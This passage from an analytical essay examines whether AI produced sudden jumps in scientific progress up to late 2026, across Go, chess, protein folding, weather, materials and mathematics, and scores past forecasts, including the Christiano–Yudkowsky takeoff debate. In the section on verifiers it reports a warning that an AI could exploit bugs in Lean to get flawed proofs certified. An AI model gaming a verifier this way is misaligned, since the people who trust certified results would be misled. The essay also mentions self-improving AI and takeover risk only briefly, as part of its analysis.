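A common reply to this evidence is that the benefits of a new technology take time to appear. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth sped up in the mid-1990s, after companies had spent years reorganising their work around computers. Blekhman expects a similar delay for AI in science.

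Productivity statistics show no jump so far. In November 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier. That is about the average rate since 1947 and at the low end of the range for the past two years.

A large effect in one part of the economy would be hard to see in these figures. Suppose AI doubled output per hour in a tenth of all work. By Amdahl's formula, output per hour in the whole economy would rise by

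$$\frac{1}{0.9 + 0.1/2} - 1 \approx 5.3\%$$

Spread over five years, that is about one extra percentage point a year. Productivity growth varies by that much for other reasons, so detecting the increase might take several years of data.

Delay can explain the lack of a measured jump better in some fields than in others. Meteorologists check every forecast within days, so delay can't explain why the gain in predicting pressure patterns is modest. In drug development, few molecules that AI designed in the early 2020s could have finished phase 3 by 2026, so the lack of approved drugs is weak evidence about how good the molecules are. The phase 2 results are more informative, and they will become much more so once there are a hundred completed trials instead of ten. In materials science, delay becomes a less convincing explanation each year. Chemists have had GNoME's predictions since 2023, and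 if the list was as valuable as DeepMind suggested, some of its crystals should soon appear in useful products.

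## Is there one general explanation for the jumps?

A general explanation has to account for why some fields jumped and others didn't. Professional Go players began to improve much faster after 2016, AlphaFold2 was a discontinuity by some trends, and mathematics broke from its trend in 2026. But chess programs stayed close to their trend, weather forecasts gained only about three years' worth of progress on their main metric, and nobody has measured a jump in new materials, drugs or software releases.

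Steady AI progress can change a field suddenly when it passes a useful standard, but that doesn't explain which fields will change. Five other explanations address that question: answers that are easy to check, a list of conditions from DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, unused stocks of data or problems, the breadth of what AI has read, and quirks of measurement and attention. We can test each one by looking at which fields it predicts will jump and which it predicts won't.

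### Cheap checking

A search like FunSearch can succeed even if nearly every attempt fails, because it makes so many attempts. If each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in 3,000 independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. But this helps only if there is a practical way to pick out the right answers.

| Time to check one answer | Time to check 1,000 answers |
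|---|---|
| 1 second | 17 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 83 hours |
| 1 week | 19 years |

Repeated attempts therefore need a verifier, a program or procedure that quickly decides whether a proposed answer is right. People are often too slow for this. Early in 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI that he had counted 12 or 13 new papers in two months that mentioned the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem, and that all but one were nonsense. He used to spot such a paper in ten seconds, but it now takes him a few minutes because language models can write plausible text about the conjecture.

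The verifier must also be very accurate. Suppose it accepts every right answer but also 1 percent of wrong ones. If *p* is 0.1 percent, then among 1,000 attempts it will accept about one right answer and ten wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right only about 9 percent of the time. This is why Lean is valuable in mathematics. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that nobody had yet needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several results without one had been wrong enough to withdraw. But he warns that bugs in Lean have allowed proofs that 0 equals 1, and that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such flaws. More attempts make that more likely, because each one could find a flaw in the verifier instead of a valid proof.

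A verifier helps in two ways. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, notes that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense proofs, because the verifier rejects them and makes the model try again. Developers can also use the verifier's results as rewards in training, which raises *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If training raises *p* from 0.1 to 1 percent, a 95 percent chance of success takes about 300 attempts instead of 3,000.

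This explanation predicts sudden progress mainly where results can be checked quickly. Proofs about software support it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Such work used to take experts years. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. The new proofs cover narrower properties, such as whether a test program can crash with a memory error on inputs up to a certain size, so the two efforts aren't directly comparable. But the scale is new, with Claude writing a billion lines of Rocq, a proof language similar to Lean, for this one project, according to Keles (2026) in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*.

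Translating known mathematics into Lean has also become much faster. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that, working largely on its own, Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days. Claude proved 29,500 intermediate theorems to do so. Andrew Wiles had published a written proof in 1995, and mathematicians had been working on a Lean version since 2024.

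Slow checking also helps explain the lack of a jump in biology and materials science. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) describes how Claude, in under four weeks, made more than 30 programs for predicting and designing biological molecules about four times faster. Faster programs can produce more designs, but researchers still need laboratory tests to find out which ones work. Anthropic is sponsoring a protein design competition that includes laboratory tests of more than 5,000 designs.

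Chess and weather are harder to explain. Every chess game ends in a definite result, and meteorologists can immediately test a new model on decades of past weather. Checking is about as easy as it could be in both fields, yet neither had a jump equal to ten years of earlier progress on its main metric.

The mathematical results of 2026 also fit this explanation less well than one might expect. An OpenAI model wrote the unit distance proof in ordinary mathematical language in one attempt, and people checked it. More than half of OpenAI's October results had no complete Lean proof. Leech and colleagues report that each result took about three hours of ordinary computing, which they put very roughly at 1 to 20 million tokens. If one attempt used 100,000 tokens, that would allow only 10 to 200 attempts per problem. Early in the year, Litt had expected models to solve some mildly interesting conjectures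 given a million attempts at each. Most of the improvement since then must therefore have come from a higher chance of success per attempt. Training on problems with checkable answers may have raised that chance, but it is unclear by how much.

A verifier's usefulness also depends on what people ask it to check. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specification, which means stating exactly what a program should do. Their company sells verification services, so it benefits if customers believe this, but Keles, who is very optimistic about AI-written proofs, also warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs. Developers who use AI write 17 times as much code but release only 1.3 times as much software, perhaps partly because a computer can check that code passes its tests but not whether anyone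 wants the product.

### Hassabis's three conditions

Hassabis (2024), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, his Nobel lecture, lists what makes a problem suitable for AI:

1. The number of possible solutions is enormous.
2. There is a clear objective to optimise, such as winning a game.
3. There is plenty of data, an accurate and efficient simulator, or both.

These conditions describe how AlphaGo and AlphaFold worked. A neural network learns from the data or simulator which options are plausible, and the program then searches among those for the one that best meets the objective. If a Go player has 200 legal moves at each turn, there are about 10²³ ways to play the next ten moves. A network that narrows each choice to five plausible moves leaves fewer than 10 million.

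Easy checking and Hassabis's conditions overlap as explanations, since a clear objective often provides a way to check answers. They differ most on proteins. The only way to be sure of a new protein's predicted structure is a slow experiment, so AlphaFold2 couldn't make thousands of guesses and keep the right one. But DeepMind could train it on the structures that biologists had already determined. Hassabis's third condition therefore explains AlphaFold2's success better than easy checking does.

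The conditions work less well for predicting which fields will jump. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis names weather, materials, nuclear fusion and fundamental mathematics as areas where DeepMind works on problems of this kind. Weather forecasting had decades of data, a clear measure of error and physics-based simulators, but AI's gain was modest. Chess met all three conditions for decades, but AlphaZero was only one or two years ahead.

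Materials science shows that a clear objective can be the wrong one. DeepMind's GNoME searched for stable crystals, and a computer can estimate stability. But chemists want crystals they can make and use, and those qualities are much harder to calculate. Drug development has a similar problem. A computer can score how well a molecule should bind to a protein, but no simulator can yet predict reliably whether the molecule will cure a patient. Hassabis hopes to simulate a whole cell, so that researchers could explore ideas on a computer and use the laboratory only to confirm them. If he succeeds, biology will meet the third condition much better than it does now.

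Hassabis offered these conditions as a way to choose problems that AI can solve, and they work fairly well for that. But a field can meet all of them and still improve smoothly, as chess did.

### Overhang

An overhang is a stock of data, computing power, money or untried problems that a new method can use up quickly. If an overhang causes a jump, progress should speed up sharply and then slow down. Suppose 1,000 neglected problems are within AI's reach, and AI solves a fifth of the remaining ones each month. It solves 200 in the first month, 160 in the second and 17 in the twelfth.

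Proteins fit this pattern best. AlphaFold2 learned from structures collected over half a century, and scores on single proteins then stayed close to their 2020 level. Predicting RNA structures, where much less data exists, has remained difficult. The supply of protein predictions followed the same pattern because there were soon hardly any left to make. Hassabis recalls that DeepMind predicted the structures of all 200 million known proteins over about a year. But this overhang of data explains the size of the advance better than its timing, which depended on a new method.

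Chess had a smaller burst of progress. Stockfish improved sharply when its developers added a neural network in 2020, then its progress slowed. The new method seems to have already produced most of the gains it could, although frequent draws may also hide further improvement.

In mathematics, the overhang could be the many questions that nobody had seriously tried to answer. Litt points out that even a simple idea for a construction may take him several days to try, and that he usually has more interesting things to do. With AI, the first obvious attempt takes very little effort. In Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026), Thomas Bloom suggests that mathematicians' limited time and attention may have held back progress. The early successes on little-known Erdős problems fit this explanation well.

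But neglected problems can't fully explain the jumps. If they did, AI should have solved the easy ones and then slowed down. Instead, the monthly number of solved problems kept rising until at least August, and the problems became harder. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, points out that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came exactly six months after the disproof of the unit distance conjecture. In between, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.

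Even famous problems can be neglected. *Why no one is trying to solve math's greatest mystery* (Howlett, 2026) reported in May that hardly anyone was working on the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians were avoiding it because so many people had failed, not because they had overlooked an easy question, so low-effort first attempts would not have been enough.

The overhang might instead consist of published methods that nobody had combined. This version fits the evidence from 2026 better, because a stock of combinations could include the tools for very hard problems. The stock could also grow as AI uses it. Leech and colleagues describe OpenAI's 62-page proof on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. The proof depends on two other new results from the same October release, and nobody had confirmed either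 result when Leech and colleagues wrote. Since each new theorem can help prove others, the slowdown may come much later than a count of existing methods would suggest. However, this version hardly predicts anything until the slowdown comes.

### Breadth

Specialists usually know a few areas of their subject very well. If mathematics had 60 areas, there would be 1,770 pairs of areas, and a mathematician who knew three areas would cover only three of those pairs. A language model trained on all 60 would have at least some exposure to both areas in every pair. If this breadth causes the jumps, the most surprising results should connect distant areas.

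The unit distance proof did exactly that, by using number theory to answer a question about points in a plane. So did some later proofs:

- For Erdős Problem 1196, human mathematicians had started from Erdős's own approach, which used probability. The AI took a different route and reached a proof in less than a page, according to Physics World.
- The proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis contains a new sieve, a method for counting primes and similar numbers. Leech and colleagues note that the paper describes its own contribution as making two existing methods compatible.
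- The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, in the view of the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites.

According to Williams, Terence Tao said in March that proving the Riemann hypothesis would probably take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Hassabis likewise expects the biggest scientific advances of the next ten to twenty years to come from combining fields.

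Breadth can't explain the earlier cases, though. AlphaZero started with only the rules of its games, and AlphaFold2 worked only on proteins. Breadth also can't explain why mathematics changed in 2026, because language models already had broad knowledge years earlier. Early in 2026, Litt described models as superhuman in their knowledge of some areas but much worse at using it than a graduate student with the same knowledge would be. When he asked one to prove something in algebraic geometry, it mostly looked for a similar result in the literature and added one or two steps. The models then got better at reasoning, which made their knowledge more useful.

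People also supplied some of the connections. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) relays Levent Alpöge's account of how he and Claude found their proof. Alpöge began with an easier setting, then steered the work towards another in which he hoped to combine two ideas. Near the end, Claude made a crucial suggestion. The proof drew on both the model's wide range and Alpöge's expert sense of where to look.

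Category theory is an awkward case for this explanation. Bloom told Physics World in May that, as far as he knew, AI had done nothing interesting in it. The field is very abstract and known for connecting other areas of mathematics, so a model trained on many of those areas might be expected to do well there. Bloom was speaking before the October release, so his statement may no longer be true. Nobody has counted how many of the October proofs connect distant areas. Mathematicians talk most about the surprising ones, so without a count we can't tell whether AI makes such connections more often than people do.

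### Metrics and attention

Some apparent jumps come from what people count, such as predicted crystals that nobody has made, or the share of weather targets on which AI is ahead, even slightly.

Attention can create a similar illusion, because more problems get solved when more people try AI on them. Litt also suspected that some researchers were overstating how much AI helped them, because a new tool is fun to use and few had tested its effects rigorously. He guessed at the time that better literature searches had raised mathematicians' productivity by a percent or two.

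If these effects explain the jumps, the jumps should disappear on metrics that researchers chose long before AI arrived, but some don't. Mathematicians have tracked the exponent for multiplying tables of numbers since 1969, and the October result is at least 13 years ahead of the trend. The improvement in professional Go still appears when researchers apply the same test to every game since 1950. The Riemann hypothesis was also already famous before AI.

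Measuring jumps in years of earlier progress also makes the same gain count for more in a slow field. A gain of 100 Elo points equals two years of progress if programs had been gaining 50 points a year, but 100 years if they had been gaining one. Faster computers and better software had already been improving chess programs and weather forecasts for decades, so AI had to beat a fast trend in those fields. Computers and software had not given professional Go players or mathematicians the same help on most of their problems.

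### Comparing the explanations

The table below treats each explanation as if it were the only one. "Yes" means the explanation predicts what happened, "no" means it predicts something else, and a dash means it makes no clear prediction.

| Case | What happened | Cheap checking | Hassabis's conditions | Overhang | Breadth | Metric or attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of chess programs | No jump | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
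| Professional Go play | Faster improvement | Yes | – | Partly | No | No |
| Protein structure prediction | A jump by some trends | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Mathematics in 2026 | Much faster progress | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Weather forecasting | Small gain | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Materials and drugs | No measured jump | Yes | Partly | – | – | Yes |

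Easy checking fits the jump in professional Go, because players improved once they could use a strong program to check any move at home. Overhang fits only partly, because the programs' better moves gave players a stock of new knowledge to learn from, but the data end in 2021, too early to show whether improvement slowed as players used up that stock.

No single explanation in the table covers all the cases, but most of them can be combined. Checking and Hassabis's conditions help explain where AI can become very good, while overhang and breadth help explain how much there was for it to find. Overhang does compete with continued improvement in AI, because overhang implies a future slowdown and continued improvement doesn't. The measurement explanation competes with all the others, because any part of a jump that comes from the metric needs no other cause.

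The simplest explanation that fits the table is that jumps occur where answers are quick to check and earlier progress was slow. In chess and weather forecasting, answers were quick to check, but earlier progress was steady. In materials and drugs, progress has been slow, but so has checking. Mathematics and professional Go met both conditions. Proteins also fit if we count the archive as checking that biologists had already done. People who disagree over whether AlphaFold2 was a discontinuity largely disagree over how slow earlier progress had been.

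This combination is promising, but we should not put much confidence in it until it predicts new cases. It uses two conditions to explain only six cases, and we arrived at it by looking at those same cases. Part of its success is also just arithmetic, since slower earlier progress makes any gain look larger when measured in years.

### How to tell the explanations apart

To tell whether a jump came from better AI or from trying neglected problems, researchers could give an old model far more attempts at the problems that a new one has solved. If the old model solves most of them, they were already solvable and had mainly lacked attention. If it still fails after thousands of attempts, the new model's ability matters more. FrontierMath Erdős is well suited to this test because it has a fixed set of 68 problems and a spending limit. Running it with each new model would also show whether progress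 slows as the easier problems run out.

Researchers could test how much easy checking helps within mathematics. They could give the same model equally difficult problems with and without access to Lean, and compare how many it solves with the same amount of computing. That would measure the benefit of checking while the model works, but not during training. Measuring the benefit during training would require training two otherwise similar models, one with rewards for verified proofs and one without, which would cost much more.

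The most direct test of the breadth explanation would be to train one model on number theory alone and another on all of mathematics, then see whether only the second finds proofs that connect distant areas. An easier test would be to compare the references in AI proofs with those in human proofs of similar importance. If breadth matters, the AI proofs should cite distant areas more often. Litt's observation that different models tend to solve the same problems is a reason to doubt this explanation, since mathematicians' abilities overlap much less.

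Researchers could detect the effects of attention by fixing a list of problems in advance and recording every attempt, including failures. A rise in the success rate on that list couldn't come from more people trying or from selective announcements.

Fields where answers are hard to check offer the broadest test of whether easy checking explains the jumps. Williams raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. The easy-checking explanation predicts roughly that pattern, because nobody can score a thousand wedding plans in an afternoon. If AI instead starts to produce sudden advances in fields where testing an answer takes months, general ability must matter more than easy checking.

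## Did forecasters see the jumps coming?

Forecasts can help distinguish a jump from fast progress that continues an existing trend. A result is evidence of a jump if no reasonable extension of that trend would have predicted it. Surprise alone isn't enough, because people often forecast badly even when progress is smooth.

The best-known dispute about this is between Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI from human feedback, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. They disagree mainly about "takeoff", the period when AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano predicted that the world economy would double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling now takes about 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff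 Speeds*, so Christiano expects several years of growth at about 19 percent a year, up from 3 percent now, before anything faster. Yudkowsky expects the economy to stay near its trend until AI is powerful enough to bypass it. Neither prediction has come true yet, but the reasons behind them also apply to single fields.

### Will a weaker version come first?

Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of a machine is easier to build and almost as useful, so somebody will usually build it first. AI should therefore become useful in small steps, and a field should speed up most noticeably around when AI's output matches people's. In this example, people solve 80 problems in every period and AI's output keeps doubling.

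| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| AI | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
| Total | 90 | 100 | 120 | 160 | 240 | 400 |
| Growth in total | | 11% | 20% | 33% | 50% | 67% |

How sudden this looks depends on how long each period lasts. When Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the essay online in September 2021, Christiano guessed that AI's impact would take about a year, not weeks, to double at this stage. At that rate, the growth in the table would take five years. In mathematics, the number of problems solved with AI's help doubled every six or seven weeks until August 2026, a pace at which the same growth takes about seven months. Christiano was roughly right that the rise would be smooth, but he greatly underestimated its speed, although part of the rise came from more people trying.

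Yudkowsky accepts that inventions have precursors, but denies that a precursor with 95 percent of the technology must have even a tenth of the effect. His clearest example is a nuclear reactor, in which each generation of neutrons produces *k* times as many in the next. After *n* generations, the number of neutrons is

$$N = N_0 \times k^n$$

A reactor that starts with a million neutrons has about 45 after 10,000 generations if *k* is 0.999, and about 22 billion if *k* is 1.001. Yudkowsky expects self-improving AI to cross a similar threshold.

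He also argues that important inventions often come from outside the areas that attract most investment. The Wright brothers spent almost nothing compared with the transport industry, and no other medium-sized team with a large company's computers was building anything like AlphaGo. His favourite example is that chimpanzees have nearly all the biological machinery of human brains, yet have made no progress toward reaching the Moon. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for technology, whereas AI developers aim directly at usefulness. His reply weakens the comparison, but doesn't show that useful abilities must arrive gradually.

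Christiano and Yudkowsky agree that a weaker system will come before a stronger one, but they disagree about how long before. Christiano expects an AI that can improve itself explosively in a month to arrive years before one that can do it in a day. Yudkowsky thinks the warning could be as short as a few hours.

### How they read AlphaGo and AlphaFold

Yudkowsky thinks AlphaGo shows that a small amount of new technology can break a trend. Christiano thinks the trend broke because hardly anyone had invested in Go. He expects a large laboratory to gain a lead of a few years when it takes over from individual programmers. He thinks such a lead is much harder to gain, though still possible, in an industry that already spends hundreds of billions.

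AI Impacts did not measure the jump in Go, but Christiano made a rough estimate in a follow-up discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky a week later. He put DeepMind's best self-taught program about 3,200 Elo points above the best program of 2012. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, so this was 16 years of progress at the earlier rate in about five years, which put Go 11 years ahead of the trend. More computing power during games explained at least two of those 11 years, and ratings from self-play tend to exaggerate differences. Christiano's final guess was still that Go had jumped about ten years ahead of the trend, more than he had first thought.

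A ten-year lead is exactly the minimum for a discontinuity. But DeepMind built up this lead over several versions, so it is better evidence of a trend break than of a single jump. Christiano thought AlphaGo had beaten the best humans only slightly ahead of schedule.

Yudkowsky worried that an earlier version of the estimate used handicap stones because someone had looked back and picked the metric that made progress seem predictable. Christiano answered that the graph of past progress was made before AlphaGo, and that he was using "stone" only as a name for a fixed difference in Elo. This answers the objection for Go, though choosing a metric in hindsight is a real risk.

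Forecasters outside DeepMind had only partial warning of AlphaGo. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median estimate of the chance that AI would beat a top Go player in 2016 was about 30 percent before AlphaGo became widely known. It rose to 90 percent after DeepMind announced AlphaGo's match against Fan Hui. Even the 30 percent estimate may have reflected a hint from Demis Hassabis that a breakthrough was coming.

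AlphaFold2 is a harder case for Christiano. Yudkowsky pointed out that it shocked a field that the first AlphaFold had already shocked, and that only AlphaFold2 was good enough to start replacing experiments. Christiano said he didn't know what AlphaFold2 was good for or how many people worked on the problem, and guessed that its value was small. This was a weak reply, since academic groups had been competing at CASP since 1994. A better reply is that progress had sped up before DeepMind arrived, and that AlphaFold2 was only about three years ahead of that faster trend.

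Forecasts made before 2020 suggest that the breakthrough was early but not unthinkable. From early 2019, Metaculus users gave more than an 80 percent chance of a protein-folding breakthrough by 2031. If that chance was spread evenly over the 12 years, the chance of success by the end of 2020 was about

$$1 - 0.2^{2/12} \approx 24\%$$

AlphaFold2 did not meet the question's strict definition of a breakthrough, so the comparison is loose. Even for one expert, Mohammed AlQuraishi, the size of the surprise depended on the metric. AlphaFold2 arrived two years earlier than he expected when measured by average scores, and nearly ten years earlier when measured by errors in ångströms.

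### The Olympiad forecasts

Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find an event they clearly disagreed about. They considered whether income from Codex, an early AI programming tool, would grow smoothly, but could not agree on a bet. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a two-day, six-problem contest for school students.

In early 2022, Christiano recorded the forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8 percent chance that an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad would win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, and a 4 percent chance that it would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at 16 percent or higher.

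On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental reasoning model had performed at gold-medal level on the International Math Olympiad. OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei said the model had two sessions of four and a half hours, like the students, had no tools or internet access, and had to write its proofs in ordinary language (quoted in Willison 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). Google's model also reached gold. Christiano confirmed that the event had happened.

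Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but both men had thought gold unlikely. A common way to compare two forecasts is to take the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they gave to what happened:

$$\log_2\frac{0.16}{0.08} = 1 \text{ bit}$$

Someone who had trusted the two equally would now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano, a shift of one bit. If AI had failed, Christiano would have gained only log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. A one-bit shift may be too large, since both had thought about the question for only a few hours. One commenter suggested that observers should shift their weights by about 5 percent instead.

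Christiano had also written that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 percent to perhaps 40, and his probability of a fast takeoff from 30 percent to 50. But he said he would learn little from it about whether trends continue, because there was almost no trend to extend, or about crowded fields, because few people had invested in theorem proving. The result therefore counts against his forecast but doesn't show that progress was discontinuous.

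A trend appeared well before the medal. By April 2024, an AI system could solve 27 of 30 Olympiad geometry problems, slightly more than an average gold medallist. DeepMind reached silver-medal standard that July, and a prediction market then put the chance of gold by 2025 at about 69 percent. Some people had expected gold even before these results. Soon after the market opened in 2022, one trader pushed its estimate down from 58 percent to 40, still far above either man's figure. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a bet made after GPT-4 came out.

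### Eighteen months of forecasts

The Olympiad forecasts were part of a wider pattern. The blog Planned Obsolescence reported that progress in language models had surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the 18 months to October 2026 and found much the same:

- Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, fell furthest short, along with the general public.
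- AI experts came closer but also expected too little.
- AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. What they expected in six months usually took between six and 18.

Some of these errors were small. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Other errors were much larger. In March 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 if trends continued, but models had reached 94 percent by September 2026.

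Forecasts for a single year have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which the median forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40 percent. The actual best score was 40.7 percent. The same forecasters were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a hacking test, and about 13 too low on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks. Their FrontierMath forecast shows that progress in 2025 was predictable on at least that test. That forecast was also higher than Todd's for a year later, so part of his error came from misreading the trend, not from a later jump.

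### Famous problems

Forecasts for the Millennium Prize Problems are harder to judge because mathematicians rarely attach dates and probabilities to them. In March 2026, Terence Tao described what a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would probably require, but he didn't forecast when one would come. In April, David Bessis described a scenario in which an AI company proved the hypothesis within a year. This was good foresight, but he gave it no probability, so it can't be scored as a forecast.

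These problems also provide a test of how much warning weaker results give.

| Result | Weaker AI result | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold2 | AlphaFold | 2 years |
| Olympiad gold | Olympiad silver | 1 year |
| Go win against Lee Sedol | Win against Fan Hui | 5 months |
| Separation of VP and VNP | Cubic lower bound | 7 weeks |
| Riemann hypothesis | Quasi-Riemann hypothesis | 45 days |
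| Unit distance disproof | None on the same problem | – |

A weaker version of a result usually came before the full one, as Christiano expects. But in the autumn of 2026 the gap was only weeks, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expects. Weaker results on other problems gave more warning. AI had been solving steadily harder Erdős problems for months before the unit distance disproof, though few people expected such a famous problem to be solved next.

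The October result on multiplying tables of numbers may matter more than the famous proofs. AI Impacts said it would expect more discontinuities from AI if recent progress included a large one on a metric people had already worked to improve. If the proof is correct, this result seems to qualify, since mathematicians had been trying to lower that exponent since 1969. However, AI Impacts was writing about jumps in AI's own ability, and this was a jump in mathematics.

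### Why forecasts fail without a jump

Forecasters can miss progress by choosing the wrong metric. Someone who followed only the number of famous problems solved by AI would have seen no progress until 2026, while AI's scores on easier mathematics rose every year. Metaculus users, by contrast, predicted too much progress in 2019 on a test of how well language models could predict a standard text, mostly because of how the question was worded.

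Forecasters can also ignore an existing trend. Hiroshi Yamashita's 2011 forecast for Go followed the trend and was off by only a year. Christiano complains that DeepMind could always find an expert with a much worse forecast to quote in its publicity. Quoting that expert makes a result look like a jump even if it could have been predicted from the trend.

A third mistake is to extend a curve as if it were a straight line. The best score on FrontierMath rose from 2 percent in November 2024 to 40.7 percent at the end of 2025, and a straight line through those points reaches about 67 percent in September 2026. If the problems' difficulties follow a bell curve and AI improves steadily, the score should instead reach about 85 percent. The actual score was 94 percent, so assuming a straight line would account for about two-thirds of the straight-line forecast's error. But this conclusion depends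 on the starting point. OpenAI's announcement of o3 raised the best score to 24 percent in December 2024. Starting from there, both methods predict only about 54 percent, and the actual score looks like a sharp acceleration.

Finally, people are overconfident. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, asked readers for ranges they were 90 percent sure would contain the answer. One question was what share of human contestants AI would beat in a programming contest by 2027. The ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at least half will miss the answer, whatever it is. Many of these people will be surprised in 2027 even if progress is smooth.

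### A practical method

Forecasters can avoid many of these errors by predicting AI's ability and its effect on a field separately:

1. Plot AI's own performance on a metric that gives credit for weak results, such as a rating or a score on easier problems. Draw both a straight line and a curve, and check whether anyone is about to spend far more than before.
2. Find the level at which AI's results become useful, such as beating the best player or matching an experiment. Estimate when each line reaches it, and report the whole range of dates.
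3. Ask which step AI won't speed up, and how long the field will take to get past it.

The table applies the first two steps to three past cases, using only data from before each event.

| Threshold | Trend | Predicted date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best Go players | 5 to 7 stones to gain from 2012, at one a year | 2017–2019 | 2016–2017 |
| Score 90 on the hardest proteins | From 60 in 2018, at 5.6 to 10 points a year | 2021–2024 | 87 in 2020 |
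| Prove the Riemann hypothesis | VibeMathed's highest importance score, from 40 in May 2026 to 65 in late July | September–November 2026 | November 2026 |

The method would have given useful warnings, though AI succeeded in Go and proteins somewhat earlier than the trends implied. The Riemann estimate is the weakest because it extends the trend in a rough, partly automatic score to 100, the value VibeMathed gives the hypothesis, and equal steps on that scale may not be equally hard. Yudkowsky's objection also applies to all three trends, because it is easy to find a suitable line once the answer is known. A fair test requires people to publish the metric, threshold and range of dates beforehand.

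The third step matters most for predicting changes outside AI. In professional Go, the slow step was getting a strong program into players' hands, and for a new drug it is clinical trials. In mathematics, it may be understanding. A forecaster who had correctly predicted the date of the Riemann proof would still have to estimate how long people will need to learn from 17 million lines of Lean.
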